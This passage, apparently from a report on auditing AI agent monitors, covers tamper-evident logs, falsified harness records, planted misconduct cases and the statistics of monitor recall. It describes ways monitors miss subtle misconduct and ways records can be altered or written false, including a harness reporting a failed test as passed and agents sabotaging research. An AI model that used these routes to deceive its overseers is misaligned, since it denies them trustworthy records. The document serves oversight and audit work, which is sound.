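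Regular test signals can expose such an outage. Every ten minutes, Pellworth's software could send a harmless, marked session through each channel and raise an alarm if the monitor did not score it. A three-hour outage would leave about 18 signals unscored, but a four-minute outage would have only about a 40% chance of affecting one. Each channel needs its own signal because one sent through the website would still reach the monitor even if nobody had connected the telephone tool. The auditor should compare the missed signals with the firm's list of outages and check that the monitor later scored the sessions it had missed.

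### Detecting changes with hashes

Once a record exists, cryptography can show whether anyone has altered it. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash or digest, which is 32 bytes long for the common SHA-256 function. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash, and the function is designed to make it infeasible to find a second file with the same hash.

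Here are four entries from Pellworth's audit trail for the £400 refund, where H stands for the hash function:

| Entry | Contents | Hash chain |
|---|---|---|
| A | 14:08: customer asks for a refund | h₁ = H(A) |
| B | 14:10: agent pays £400 to a new card | h₂ = H(h₁, B) |
| C | 14:11: agent notes that the identity check succeeded | h₃ = H(h₂, C) |
| D | 14:12: monitor scores the session 83 | h₄ = H(h₃, D) |

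In a hash chain, each hash covers the new entry and the previous hash. If a manager later changes £400 to £40 in entry B, h₂, h₃ and h₄ all change. An auditor who already has the original h₄ can recalculate the chain and see that it doesn't match. But if nobody outside Pellworth has the original h₄, the manager can recalculate every hash from h₂ onward, and the altered chain will look consistent.

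Schneier and Kelsey proposed a partial remedy in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998). The machine that keeps the log authenticates each entry with a secret key, then replaces the key with its hash and destroys the old one. An intruder who takes over the machine finds only the current key and cannot use it to recover earlier keys and forge earlier entries. A separate, trusted machine that knows the first key can later verify the whole log.

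The two cryptographers acknowledged that nothing can protect entries written after the intruder takes over, and that cryptography can reveal deletions but not prevent them. The scheme also assumes that the threat comes from an intruder. If Pellworth ran both machines, its own managers could use the first key to rewrite the log from the beginning.

A hash chain is also slow to check, because the auditor has to recalculate every later hash to verify one early entry. A Merkle tree combines the hashes in pairs instead:

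p = H(H(A), H(B))

q = H(H(C), H(D))

root = H(p, q)

The root depends on all four entries. To prove that entry C is in the log, Pellworth gives the auditor C, H(D) and p. The auditor hashes C, combines the result with H(D) to get q, combines p with q, and compares the answer with the root. This is an inclusion proof, and the auditor can check it without seeing A, B or D.

Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of 10 million entries needs no more than 24 hashes. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) compared the two methods for a log of 80 million events. Proving that the log contained a particular event could take 800 megabytes of data with a hash chain, but 3 kilobytes with Crosby and Wallach's tree.

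A consistency proof shows that a newer log extends an older one without changing it. When the log contained only A and B, its root was p. If the auditor kept p, Pellworth now needs to supply only q. The auditor combines p with q, and if the result matches the new root, A and B are still there, unaltered and in the same order. A manager who had changed B could not find any q that worked. But Crosby and Wallach stress that tampering goes undetected unless someone asks for these proofs.

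### Depositing digests with an outsider

An auditor can use these proofs only with an old root that the company could not have replaced. Stornetta (1992) explained that to prove a document existed before a certain time, someone has to cause an event that depends on the document and that others can observe. Pellworth could do this by depositing its latest root with the regulator every hour. At 32 bytes each, a year of roots would take up about 280 kilobytes and reveal nothing about customers. A manager could still alter the 14:10 entry before the 15:00 deposit, but more frequent deposits would leave less time for tampering.

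Several designs for AI agents use different kinds of deposit. *NovaFabric* (2026) seals the record of a whole session, adds a trusted timestamp and enters it in a Merkle log. *aiAuthZ* (2026) numbers and chains each decision to allow or refuse an agent's use of a tool, and lets the operator copy the latest hash to outside storage that accepts additions but not changes. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out why an outside deposit matters: an auditor who relies on a log kept entirely within the operator's systems still has to trust the operator.

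In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) describe a system that publishes its roots on a public blockchain. In their tests, it detected every edit, deletion and reordering, and added about 48 millionths of a second per event. Publishing the roots cost $2.30 per 100,000 events. If each of Pellworth's 10 million sessions generated ten events, publishing would cost about $2,300 a year, which is too little to justify not doing it.

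Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a public blockchain mainly for parties that have not agreed on a neutral intermediary. A regulator can name one, or accept the deposits itself, so regulated deployers could usually use something simpler. They also say that completeness is not a goal of their system, which protects the events that reach it but cannot show whether any are missing.

### The precedent of Certificate Transparency

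The best working example of such a log is Certificate Transparency, which helps protect websites from impersonation. A browser connecting to a bank's website relies on a certificate, issued by a certification authority, to confirm the site's identity. If an authority issues a certificate in the bank's name to a criminal, the criminal can impersonate the bank.

*RFC 9162*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies how public logs can expose such certificates. The authority submits each certificate to a log, which returns a signed timestamp as a receipt. The bank watches the logs for certificates it did not request. Anyone with a receipt can demand proof that the certificate is in the log (an inclusion proof), and an operator that can't provide one has broken the rules. This system, Certificate Transparency, now protects billions of certificates, according to *Right to History* (2026), which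 applies the same kind of log to the actions of AI agents.

The designers also gave authorities a reason to log every certificate, because they intend browsers eventually to refuse any that are not in a log. A similar rule could work for AI agents whenever an outside company carries out the action. If Pellworth's card processor rejected refunds that arrived without a receipt from the log, the agent could not issue a refund without logging it. The rule would not prevent false notes in Pellworth's own files, because no outsider has to accept those.

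A dishonest operator can also keep two versions of a log. Pellworth could give the regulator a root calculated with £400 in entry B and give a customer's lawyer one calculated with £40. Both versions would pass every inclusion and consistency proof, so the regulator and lawyer would discover the fraud only by comparing roots. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. Crosby and Wallach suggest that auditors exchange the roots they receive, or that the operator publish them where everyone sees the same ones.

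### Entries that were false when written

Entry C in Pellworth's log, the agent's note that the identity check succeeded, was false when the agent wrote it. A hash would show only that the entry hadn't been changed since. To discover that it was false, the auditor would need a record that the agent didn't write, such as the identity-checking service's log, which would contain no check for that customer.

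In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this problem on harnesses, the software that runs an AI agent and usually also writes its session record. They gave one harness a hash chain and made it falsify 28 records as it wrote them. It left out a reply from the model in 14 and invented a sentence in the other 14. The hash chain passed verification all 28 times. The researchers had kept a second record, outside the harness, of the messages between the harness and the model and of the programs the harness started. Checking the harness's records against the outside record, and the reverse, exposed all 28 falsifications.

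They then tested the comparison on records from another developer's model, using rules fixed in advance. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. When people carefully read altered and unaltered records without the second record, a majority flagged only 37% of the altered ones and also flagged 10% of the unaltered ones.

Records can also be incomplete without dishonesty. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejects a reply if the model requests several actions at once, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records lacked actions that the model had requested. A monitor could therefore read every record and still not see everything the model tried to do. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

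A second record can also be wrong. When the researchers made a harness report a failed software test as passed, both to the model and in its own record, the log of messages contained the same falsehood. Only the log of programs showed the test's real result. A deployer that controls the second record could also rewrite it. But the AI provider may have its own copy, and in one set of runs the provider's copies of all 708 model calls matched the researchers' record exactly. These tasks took at most seven minutes, so the comparison may be harder for agents that work for days.

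### Sampling for altered records

If nobody outside the firm kept old hashes, the auditor can compare a random sample of records with an independent copy, such as the provider's. If a share p of the records has been altered, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of records are altered, the chance that a sample of 300 includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%. An auditor who finds no alterations in 300 records can therefore be fairly confident that the share is below 1%. Up to 97,000 of Pellworth's 9.7 million records could still have been altered. Reducing the limit to 0.1% would take a sample of about 3,000.

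Random sampling can detect widespread alteration, but it is unlikely to find a few records that someone changed to hide a scandal. If Pellworth had altered 20 records, a sample of 300 would have about a 1 in 1,600 chance of including any of them. With a root deposited before the change, the auditor could detect even one altered record among the 9.7 million. Without old roots, the auditor should add to the sample the records that someone would have had most reason to change, such as those of the largest refunds and of sessions that led to complaints.

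The auditor should draw the sample from the independent copy, because a sample from Pellworth's own log could not include a record that Pellworth had deleted. Pellworth should also hand over its log, or at least a root that covers it, before it learns which records the auditor has chosen. Otherwise it could restore those records and leave the rest altered.

### Standards for logging

Two unfinished technical standards are meant to add detail to the AI Act's logging duties. CEN/CLC/JTC 21, the joint AI committee of two European standards bodies, expects to publish *prEN 18229-1* in May 2027 and *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, the European version of an international standard, that June. Companies would then have about six months before the first duties apply.

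VDE, a German electrical engineering association, lists what the European draft covers, including how to choose which events to log and which events deployers need for monitoring. Its list does not mention comparing the log with an independent record. Zhao recommends that official guidance ask deployers to name, for each type of consequential action in every deployment, a second system that records it, such as a mail gateway, and to compare the two records routinely. Regulators could adopt that recommendation without waiting for the standards.

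### Privacy and retention

Pellworth's session records contain names, travel plans and payment details, so every extra copy creates a privacy risk. Depositing only hashes avoids most of that risk. An outsider could still guess the contents of a short, predictable entry, hash the guess and compare the result with the deposited hash, so the firm should add random data to each entry before hashing it.

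An auditor can read selected records without getting access to all of them. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, so an auditor investigating three events in a thousand receives three keys. But if a court forced the company to hand over the master key for a batch, the whole batch would become readable. Their system also leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly because some providers may forbid customers to log it. Leaving it out protects privacy and trade secrets, but if a monitor relied on the reasoning, an auditor could not later check everything the monitor had used.

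A firm can delete old records without breaking the chain of hashes. *aiAuthZ* erases the encrypted contents of an entry at the end of its retention period, keeps the hash and the decision, and logs the erasure as a new entry. Crosby and Wallach describe a log from which a firm can delete old events under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted nothing else. With either method, an auditor could still confirm that an old session took place and that nobody had changed its entry, but could no longer read the session to judge whether the monitor scored it correctly.

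To test a claim about a whole year, an auditor needs some full session records from every month, and the AI Act's six-month retention minimum doesn't guarantee that. Keeping every record for longer would solve the problem but would considerably reduce customers' privacy. A less intrusive rule would let the regulator choose one session in 1,000 at random from the provider's list at the end of each month, and require the deployer to keep those records in full until the audit is over. Pellworth would then keep about 10,000 sessions a year and could delete the other 9,990,000 on schedule.

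## Testing the monitor with planted cases of known bad behaviour

Complete and unaltered records can prove that Pellworth's monitor read a session and gave it a score of 12, but not that 12 was the right score. To check the scores, an auditor needs sessions that are known to be bad, and the most direct way to get them is to write them. Testers put these sessions, called planted cases, into the monitoring pipeline to see whether anyone catches them.

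The FCA used the same idea when it entered sanctioned names into firms' screening software. Airport screening is a closer precedent because screeners, like Pellworth's reviewers, have to spot something rare and possibly disguised among a lot of harmless material.

### Fake bombs and projected images

Airports plant cases in two ways. In a covert test, a tester poses as a passenger and tries to get a gun or a fake bomb through security. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the scan of a real passenger's bag. The screener is supposed to report the weapon, and then sees a message showing whether they caught it.

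ABC News' *Undercover DHS Tests Find Widespread Security Failures* reported that Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screeners had failed 67 of 70 covert tests at American airports. The official results are classified, so the figure depends on unnamed officials. In *TSA*, his testimony to Congress as inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, Roth (2015) described the results only as "disappointing and troubling" and consistent across all eight airports. He added that the testers were auditors with no special knowledge or training. International Airport Review's *Disturbing TSA failures* relayed a source's estimate that screeners failed about 80% of tests in 2017.

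Screeners do much better on projected images. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport detected 88% of them. The figures come from different countries, so the gap between them proves little, but the methods also measure different things. Projection tests whether the person at the screen recognises a weapon in a picture, while a covert test also covers the scanners, the searches and the procedures. In one test that ABC News described, an alarm sounded, but the officers who then searched the tester by hand missed the fake explosive, a failure that image projection could not have revealed.

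An auditor who feeds planted cases straight into an AI monitor tests only the monitor. To test the filter and the reviewers too, the auditor has to insert the cases where session records enter the pipeline and follow them to the end.

Projection is also meant to keep screeners alert. People miss more weapons when weapons are rare, so the software shows them more often. This helps security, but frequent planting can raise the performance it is supposed to measure. Pellworth's auditor planted 300 cases over a year, about six a week, which is probably too few to change how reviewers work. Planting all 300 in one week might have made them unusually suspicious.

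The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the TSA had made little use of its projection results. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016) reports that the national data were incomplete every year from 2009 to 2014, partly because some machines could not upload their results automatically. When the TSA later analysed several months of data, it concluded that projection helped keep screeners vigilant but was a poor guide to what training they needed.

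### Writing the cases

The auditor begins with the behaviours that the deployer claims to catch. For Pellworth, these are the three types of misconduct it agreed with the auditor, who wrote 100 cases of each. If the list is too long to cover fully, the auditor should prioritise the behaviours that could do the most harm. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) describes a programme that did not prioritise in this way. The TSA's 2016 risk assessment included 20 possible attacks through the faster lanes for pre-approved passengers, but only one of the 30 scenarios its operations office tested the following year used those lanes.

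Almost any monitor can catch blatant misconduct, so the auditor wrote each type of case at four levels of subtlety, with 25 cases per level.

| What a reader must do to see the misconduct | Planted | Flagged | Reached a reviewer | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read one line in which the agent admits it | 75 | 75 | 70 | 64 |
| Compare one action with a written rule | 75 | 73 | 66 | 56 |
| Notice that two parts of the record disagree | 75 | 68 | 57 | 42 |
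| Follow the whole session | 75 | 54 | 37 | 22 |
| All cases | 300 | 270 | 230 | 184 |

Reviewers escalated 85% of the plainest cases, 29% of the subtlest and 61% overall. The overall figure depends on the mix of plain and subtle cases, so an auditor who had planted only the plainest would have reported 85% for the same pipeline. The parties should agree on the mix beforehand and publish the result for each level of subtlety.

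AI models can do much of the work of writing planted cases. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) used 500 artificial records of agents doing something seriously wrong, such as sabotaging research or gaining unauthorised access to data. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote each record, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether it looked realistic, and the process repeated until the record passed. The method also marks where the misconduct occurs in each record, so an auditor can check the monitor's findings against known answers.

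People should still check that every planted case breaks a rule. According to Nextgov's *TSA needs to improve undercover aviation security tests, GAO says* (2008), TSA inspectors did not record equipment failures in covert tests, partly because a fake bomb might have been so badly made that it should not have set off the alarm. If two experts independently confirm each case before the test, the deployer cannot later explain a miss by saying the case was harmless.

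### Agreeing what counts as caught

The monitor might flag a session containing a planted disclosure of customer data only because the session also contains a large but legitimate refund. If the reviewer approves the refund and closes the case, Pellworth has missed the disclosure. If the reviewer escalates the session because of the refund, the correct score is less obvious. The auditor therefore counted a case as caught only if the reviewer's note identified the planted misconduct. The same rule can apply to the monitor. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) tests monitors both with a yes-or-no answer alone and with a requirement to quote the evidence for each detection.

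The rules must also set a deadline, after which an unopened case counts as missed, and list the reasons for excluding a result. The TSA's inspection office, for example, excludes a result if the officer had faced the same test item before. GAO notes that the office must write these exclusion rules before testing begins, so that nobody can choose them afterwards to improve the score.

Equipment failures should normally count as misses. In the tests that Nextgov described, the TSA treated a test as invalid when faulty screening equipment caused the miss, but the same fault would have let a passenger through with a real bomb. Similarly, if Pellworth's monitor crashes while processing a planted case, it would also have crashed while processing a real one.

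Once the parties have agreed, the auditor can give the regulator a hash of the cases and the rules to prove that nobody changed them after seeing the results.

### Inserting, recording and removing the cases

Pellworth's auditor inserted cases at random times, including nights and weekends, and through every channel the monitor covers. For each case, the auditor recorded the monitor's score, the filter's decision, and the reviewer's decision and reasons, with the time of each. This record shows where the pipeline lost a case, but not necessarily why.

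The TSA's experience suggests caution in explaining why planted cases were missed. After each failure, its testers had to name the cause as lack of knowledge, lack of skill, or not giving the task enough importance. GAO watched testers choose one of these by default after ruling out the other two, and an earlier evaluation found that testers were unsure what the three causes meant. An auditor can establish from the records that a reviewer closed a case after 40 seconds, but would need a separate investigation to find out whether the reviewer was careless, badly trained or overworked.

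Afterwards, the auditor has to remove the planted cases from Pellworth's statistics. Otherwise, the year's count of escalated incidents would be 184 too high, and the comparison with the AI provider's bills would show the planted cases as scored sessions with no matching charge.

Removing the planted cases from any data that Pellworth uses to adjust its software is just as important. Pellworth's filter discards flags that resemble earlier false alarms, and reviewers wrongly closed 46 planted cases as harmless. If those closures stayed in that data, the filter could learn from them to discard flags for real misconduct of the same kind.

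### Who decides that an agent misbehaved

A test can't use the monitor's own flags to decide what counts as misconduct. If it did, the monitor's recall would be 100% by definition, since anything it missed would count as harmless. The author and the experts can label a finished record before the test, but when the test uses a live agent, somebody has to decide after each session whether the agent misbehaved.

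In *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026) separated the monitor from the program that checks it. The monitor blocks actions that would break European data protection rules. The checking program reads the agent's actions and the written policy to decide whether a violation got through. For example, it might check whether the agent sent a marketing email to a customer who had not consented. It never uses the monitor's rules, and the researchers cross-checked its verdicts with another independent judge.

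Checking the monitor with separate software may not be enough if both programs have the same weaknesses. Suppose a live agent misbehaves in 100 sessions and the monitor flags 70 of them. A judge built on the same AI model detects those 70 and only ten of the other 30. The auditor would then calculate recall as 70 out of 80, or 88%, when the true figure is 70%. To guard against this, people should judge a random sample of the sessions without seeing either program's verdict.

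### Choosing the set-up

An auditor has several choices to make about how to run the test.

| Option | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Finished session records | The right answer is certain and the case is repeatable | They don't test how the firm captures live sessions or blocks actions |
| Live agent told to misbehave in a sandbox | It tests capture and blocking as well | The agent may refuse, and someone must judge what it did |
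| Copy of the pipeline | It is cheap and cannot disturb customers | Its settings may differ, and it usually has no reviewers |
| Production pipeline | It includes the real settings, queue and staff | It needs safeguards and a clean-up afterwards |
| Announced test | Staff won't mistake it for an emergency | They may work more carefully than usual |
| Unannounced test | It measures ordinary performance | It needs secrecy and someone ready to intervene |
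| Cases written by the deployer | The deployer knows its systems and past incidents | It has a reason to choose easy cases |
| Cases written by the auditor | The auditor can draw on incidents at other firms | The deployer may be paying the auditor |
| Cases written by the regulator | It can give comparable cases to many firms | It may know little about each firm's systems |

A sandbox is an isolated environment where the agent cannot do real damage, for example because the payment system is a dummy. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) describes a prototype test of whether monitors can detect live agents doing side tasks.

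A monitor's recall is the share of violations it catches, so auditors need to exclude sessions in which the agent doesn't misbehave. Suppose an auditor tells an agent to make an unauthorised payment in 100 sessions. The agent refuses in 25, does nothing wrong in 15 and misbehaves in 60, of which the monitor catches 45. The monitor's recall is 45 out of 60, or 75%. If the auditor counted every session without an undetected violation as a success, the result would be 85%, because it would include the 40 sessions with no violation to catch. Kahani and colleagues avoid this error by recording refusals and harmless sessions separately.

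Their results also show that a test under ideal conditions can mislead. Their monitor relies on software that labels the personal data in each action. No attack succeeded when the labels were perfect, but up to 12% did when the researchers introduced labelling errors at a rate of 10%. A tidy copy of a production pipeline could hide the same problem, so an auditor might run thousands of cases through the copy and a few hundred of them through production as well. If the copy flags 97% of the shared cases and production flags 90%, the copy's results are too optimistic.

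The TSA has compared tests by insiders and outsiders. Local teams test screeners at their own airports, and visiting teams from headquarters repeat some of the same scenarios. GAO analysed about 15,600 tests from October 2016 to March 2018. At passenger checkpoints, detection rates were higher in the local tests in all three six-month periods, and the difference exceeded the TSA's own limit for reliable results each time. For checked baggage, the difference stayed within the limit.

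GAO saw likely reasons for the gap. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during tests. At another, a screener said staff often recognised tests because the testers always used the same bag. Yet the TSA was reporting the local rates to the White House budget office every quarter as a measure of performance.

A regulator could use the same comparison for AI monitors. The deployer would run its own tests all year, and an outsider would repeat a random sample of them with new cases of equal difficulty. If Pellworth's staff reported an end-to-end rate of 92% and the outsider found 61%, the regulator should rely on the outsider's figure and find out why the firm's was so much higher. In 2026, outside testers invited by AI developers found weaknesses in the developers' monitors, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

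Pellworth's reviewers knew that planted cases might appear at any time during the year, but not which cases were planted. Airport screeners who work with image projection are in the same position. This general notice is fairer to staff than complete secrecy, and if planting never stops, any extra care the notice encourages is a lasting improvement. The firm should tell reviewers to treat every case as real, because a reviewer who assumes an odd case is a test may act too slowly on a real one.

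Under European rules, airport screeners who miss too many projected images of weapons must retrain and pass a test before they resume work. Pellworth shouldn't copy that rule without many more planted cases. If ten reviewers shared the 230 planted cases that reached them, each would have judged only about 23, and luck could easily explain the difference between a good score and a bad one.

### Whether planted cases resemble real ones

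The main objection to this method is that it only measures how well a pipeline catches artificial misconduct. The pipeline might do worse on real misconduct, which nobody designed to be found, or better, if the planted cases were unusually hard. GovAI recognises this problem and recommends that synthetic attacks resemble real ones, but leaves open how to check the resemblance.

Airport research suggests how large the error might be. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images from their airport, with at least 12 screeners rating each image. The screeners judged that 34% of the images contained a visible flaw, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images of loose items in trays but only 8% of images of bags.

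In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) later measured how much the flaws mattered. They showed the images to 83 other screeners and found that a weapon lying at an odd angle to everything around it was easier to spot. They estimated that without such flaws, the detection rate at the airport would have been only about one percentage point lower. Leaving out images with simple, uncluttered contents lowered the rate by about ten points. For an AI monitor, too, the choice of sessions for planting misconduct may matter more than small flaws in the writing. If Pellworth's real refund disputes usually take 30 messages, five-message planted cases will probably make the pipeline look better than it is.

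The best starting point for a planted case is a real incident. The auditor can take the £400 refund from Pellworth's files, change the customer, the amount and the wording, and leave the rest of the session unchanged. But a firm's files contain only the incidents it discovered, which may be the easier ones to catch. Customer complaints, accounting errors and incidents at other firms can supply cases that no monitor flagged.

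The auditor can then test whether the planted cases look real by giving experienced reviewers 100 pairs of records, each with one planted case and one real case of the same type, and asking which is planted. Reviewers who were only guessing would be right about 50 times, and would reach 60 or more only about 3% of the time. If the reviewers are right 80 times, the auditor should ask them what gave the planted cases away and rewrite those cases. It helps to ask about specific flaws, since screeners in the airport study rated 14% of images as artificial overall but found a specific flaw in 24%.

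Human judges might miss an oddity in the planted sessions that the monitor picks up. To check for this, the auditor can also plant harmless twins, which are artificial sessions written in the same way but without the misconduct. If the monitor normally flags 1% of harmless sessions, it should flag about three of 300 twins. If it flags 60, it is probably reacting to the artificial style, and its success with the planted misconduct is much weaker evidence that it can detect real misconduct.

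Even realistic planted cases can't cover misconduct that nobody has thought of, so an auditor should report the result as a detection rate for the behaviours tested.

### Keeping the cases secret

A planted case loses most of its value once the people being tested know about it. In April 2006, inspectors from the Department of Homeland Security were partway through covert tests at 14 airports when airline security staff circulated a warning. DHS OIG's *Investigation Concerning TSA's Compromise of Covert Testing Methods* (2009) found that a TSA office forwarded the warning to about 388 employees, with details of the method and a description of one tester. A senior official recalled the message within 14 minutes, but at least 187 people had already received it. Nobody told the inspectors, who still had 11 airports to test. The TSA denied that the message had compromised the tests.

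The TSA's inspection office now takes more precautions. GAO reports that the office's testers tell an airport's security director only immediately before they start. They test several checkpoints at once and leave after the first round, because they cannot stop the news from spreading. An auditor of AI monitoring could likewise plant cases for every shift of reviewers at once, and tell only one senior person at the firm who has no role in monitoring.

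In AI monitoring, the planted cases can also leak in other ways. The monitor's supplier may keep the records the monitor reads and use them to train the next version, which could then recognise the cases. The deployer's engineers may also adjust the monitor to catch the cases it missed. This is a sensible response to a failed test, but a second test with the same cases would then exaggerate the improvement.

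The auditor should therefore vary the cases and keep some in reserve that no firm has seen. If Pellworth's monitor next year flags 98% of last year's cases but only 80% of equally difficult reserve cases, it has probably learned the old cases without getting much better at detecting misconduct. Each reserve case works only once, so the auditor has to keep writing new ones. The TSA's page *Covert Testing* explains that testers start again with harder tests once officers consistently discover their methods. Harder tests lower the score even if performance has not changed, so to compare years, the auditor also needs new cases at the old difficulty.

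Test findings need much less secrecy than the planted cases themselves. In 2025, the Department of Homeland Security restricted a key finding from covert airport tests to 13 people, none of them among the TSA's leaders. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported that the TSA, which had to fix the problem, could not formally engage with the finding for more than five months. Pellworth's auditor can avoid such a delay by telling the firm which types of misconduct it missed and at which stage, while keeping the text of unused cases private.

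### Safety, law and cost

A planted case must not cause the harm it imitates. Nextgov reported that when a TSA officer missed a fake bomb in a checked bag, the inspector stepped in before anyone loaded it onto the aircraft. Pellworth's cases use invented customers and dummy card numbers, and a test controller watches each one. If a reviewer escalates a case, the controller reveals that it is a test before anyone freezes an account, writes to a customer or shuts down the agent.

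*Investigative Operations* (GAO, 2007) sets out GAO's rules for undercover tests. Senior managers first decide whether GAO has the legal authority for a test, and investigators then write a plan. They make false documents only with tools anyone can buy, so the tested agency cannot argue a criminal would have needed inside knowledge. If they find a serious and immediate danger to the public, they stop and alert the authorities. Afterwards, they brief the agency on the results and suggest remedies.

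An auditor of AI systems could adopt most of these rules. If the first 20 planted cases show that Pellworth's monitor has stopped working, the auditor should tell the firm that day, even though this ends the test. Since few laws clearly allow an outsider to plant cases, the auditor also needs written permission from the deployer, and possibly from the companies that supply the agent and the monitor. Cases based on real sessions contain personal data, so the auditor has to replace names and other details that could identify a customer.

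Most of the cost is skilled labour. If writing and checking one case took three hours, 300 cases would take 900 hours, or about half a year's work for one person. At 15 minutes each, the 230 cases that reached reviewers would take about another 58 hours. A firm with 10 million sessions a year could afford this, but a small one might not. A regulator could spread the cost by adapting the same cases for several firms, provided it tested them all at about the same time, before the first firm's engineers could discuss the cases with anyone else.

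## Measuring how much the monitor misses

Pellworth's monitor flagged 270 of the 300 planted cases, so its measured recall is 90%. Another 300 cases of the same kinds might have produced 88% or 92%. Before judging Pellworth's claim of 95%, the auditor has to work out how much of the five-point gap could be due to chance.

### The margin of error

Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval. If auditors ran many such tests and calculated an interval after each one, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true recall. When the measured recall is p and the number of cases is n, the interval is roughly:

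p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For Pellworth, the square root is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 300), or 0.017, which makes the margin about 3.4 percentage points. A more exact method gives an interval of about 86% to 93%. Since 95% lies outside that interval, the test refutes the claim. A monitor with a true recall of 95% would miss 15 of 300 cases on average, and 30 or more in about one test in 3,500.

The interval is wider for a single type of misconduct, because the auditor planted only 100 cases of each. If the monitor flagged 90 of the 100 false entries, the interval would be about 82% to 95%. That would refute a claim that the monitor meets the agreed minimum of 99% for each type, but not quite refute a claim of 95%. The auditor needs about four times as many cases to halve the width of an interval.

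Some results are inconclusive. If the monitor had flagged 280 of the 300 cases, the interval would have been about 90% to 96%, which neither refutes nor supports a recall of 95%. The regulator therefore has to decide before the test who bears the burden of proof. With 280 cases flagged, Pellworth would pass if the auditor had to disprove the claim, but fail if Pellworth had to prove it.

### How many cases a claim needs

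Suppose Pellworth has to prove its claim, and the auditor allows no misses at all. If the monitor's true recall is r, the chance that it flags all n planted cases is rⁿ. The auditor wants n to be large enough that a monitor with a recall of only r would have at most a 5% chance of passing:

rⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln r

For a recall r of 95%, the formula gives 58.4, so the monitor has to flag all 59 cases in a test of 59. For 99%, it has to flag all 299 in a test of 299. When r is close to 1, the formula is approximately 3 / (1 − r), which statisticians call the rule of three. This approximation gives 60 and 300, which is close enough for planning a test.

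The formula assumes the cases are independent. Fifty-nine rewordings of the same refund are closer to one case than to 59, because a monitor that detects one will probably detect them all.

A test that allows no misses needs the fewest cases, but it can fail a monitor that is better than claimed. A monitor with a recall of 97% would flag all 59 cases only about 17% of the time. Allowing one miss raises the number of cases needed to 93, and allowing eight raises it to 286. With 300 cases and up to eight misses allowed, a monitor with a recall of 99% would pass more than 99% of the time.

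The firm must also report every attempt. A monitor with a recall of exactly 95% has about a 5% chance of passing the 59-case test, but a firm that quietly ran the test 14 times, with new cases each time, would have about an even chance of getting at least one pass to publish.

### How the mix of cases changes the result

A confidence interval for the miss rate covers only chance variation in which cases the auditor wrote, so it doesn't allow for the possibility that real misconduct is harder to spot than planted misconduct.

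The auditor wrote Pellworth's cases at four levels of subtlety. Suppose the auditor now sorts them into two groups, counting the two plainest levels and the easier 50 cases of the third level as plain, and the rest as subtle. The monitor flagged 194 of the 200 plain cases, or 97%, and 76 of the 100 subtle ones, or 76%. The overall figure of 90% applies only if two-thirds of real misconduct is plain, as in the test. For any other mix, the auditor multiplies each group's recall by its share of real misconduct and adds the results:

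- If four-fifths is plain, recall is 0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 76%, or 93%.
- If four-fifths is subtle, recall is 0.2 × 97% + 0.8 × 76%, or 80%.

A single test of the monitor can therefore support two figures 13 points apart. The first has an interval of about 90% to 95%, so Pellworth's claim would be only just tenable. The second has a wider interval, about 73% to 87%, because it depends mostly on the 100 subtle cases.

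Pellworth's incident files can't show which mix is more accurate, because plain cases are easier to find and so are overrepresented in the files. If the auditor publishes the recall for each group, readers can weight the results by the mix they think is right.

### Sampling the sessions the monitor didn't flag

To measure how much real misconduct the monitor misses, someone has to read real sessions it didn't flag, because planted cases can't show this. Lawyers have a well-developed version of this test, because American litigants have to hand over relevant documents from collections too large to read in full. The lawyers find the documents with search terms or software, then read a random sample of those the search didn't select. The share of the sample that is relevant is called the elusion rate.

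The method is appealing because sampling only the leftovers is easier than sampling the whole collection, and the elusion rate is easy to understand. ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, explains in *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size* that when relevant documents are rare, a random sample of the whole collection has to be burdensomely large to give a useful estimate of recall.

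A sample with no bad sessions is also easy to misread. Suppose Pellworth's auditor reads 3,000 random unflagged sessions and finds nothing bad. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 3,000, or 0.1%. Pellworth has nearly 10 million unflagged sessions, including those the monitor never read, so up to about 10,000 of them could be bad. If reviewers confirmed 400 cases among the flagged sessions that year, recall could be anywhere from 4% (400 out of 10,400) to 100%.

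A large enough sample would take too long to read. If Pellworth found 400 cases and its recall is at least 95%, it missed no more than 21. To show that with a random sample, the auditor would have to read about 1.4 million unflagged sessions and find no missed cases. At two minutes each, that is about 26 years' work for one person.

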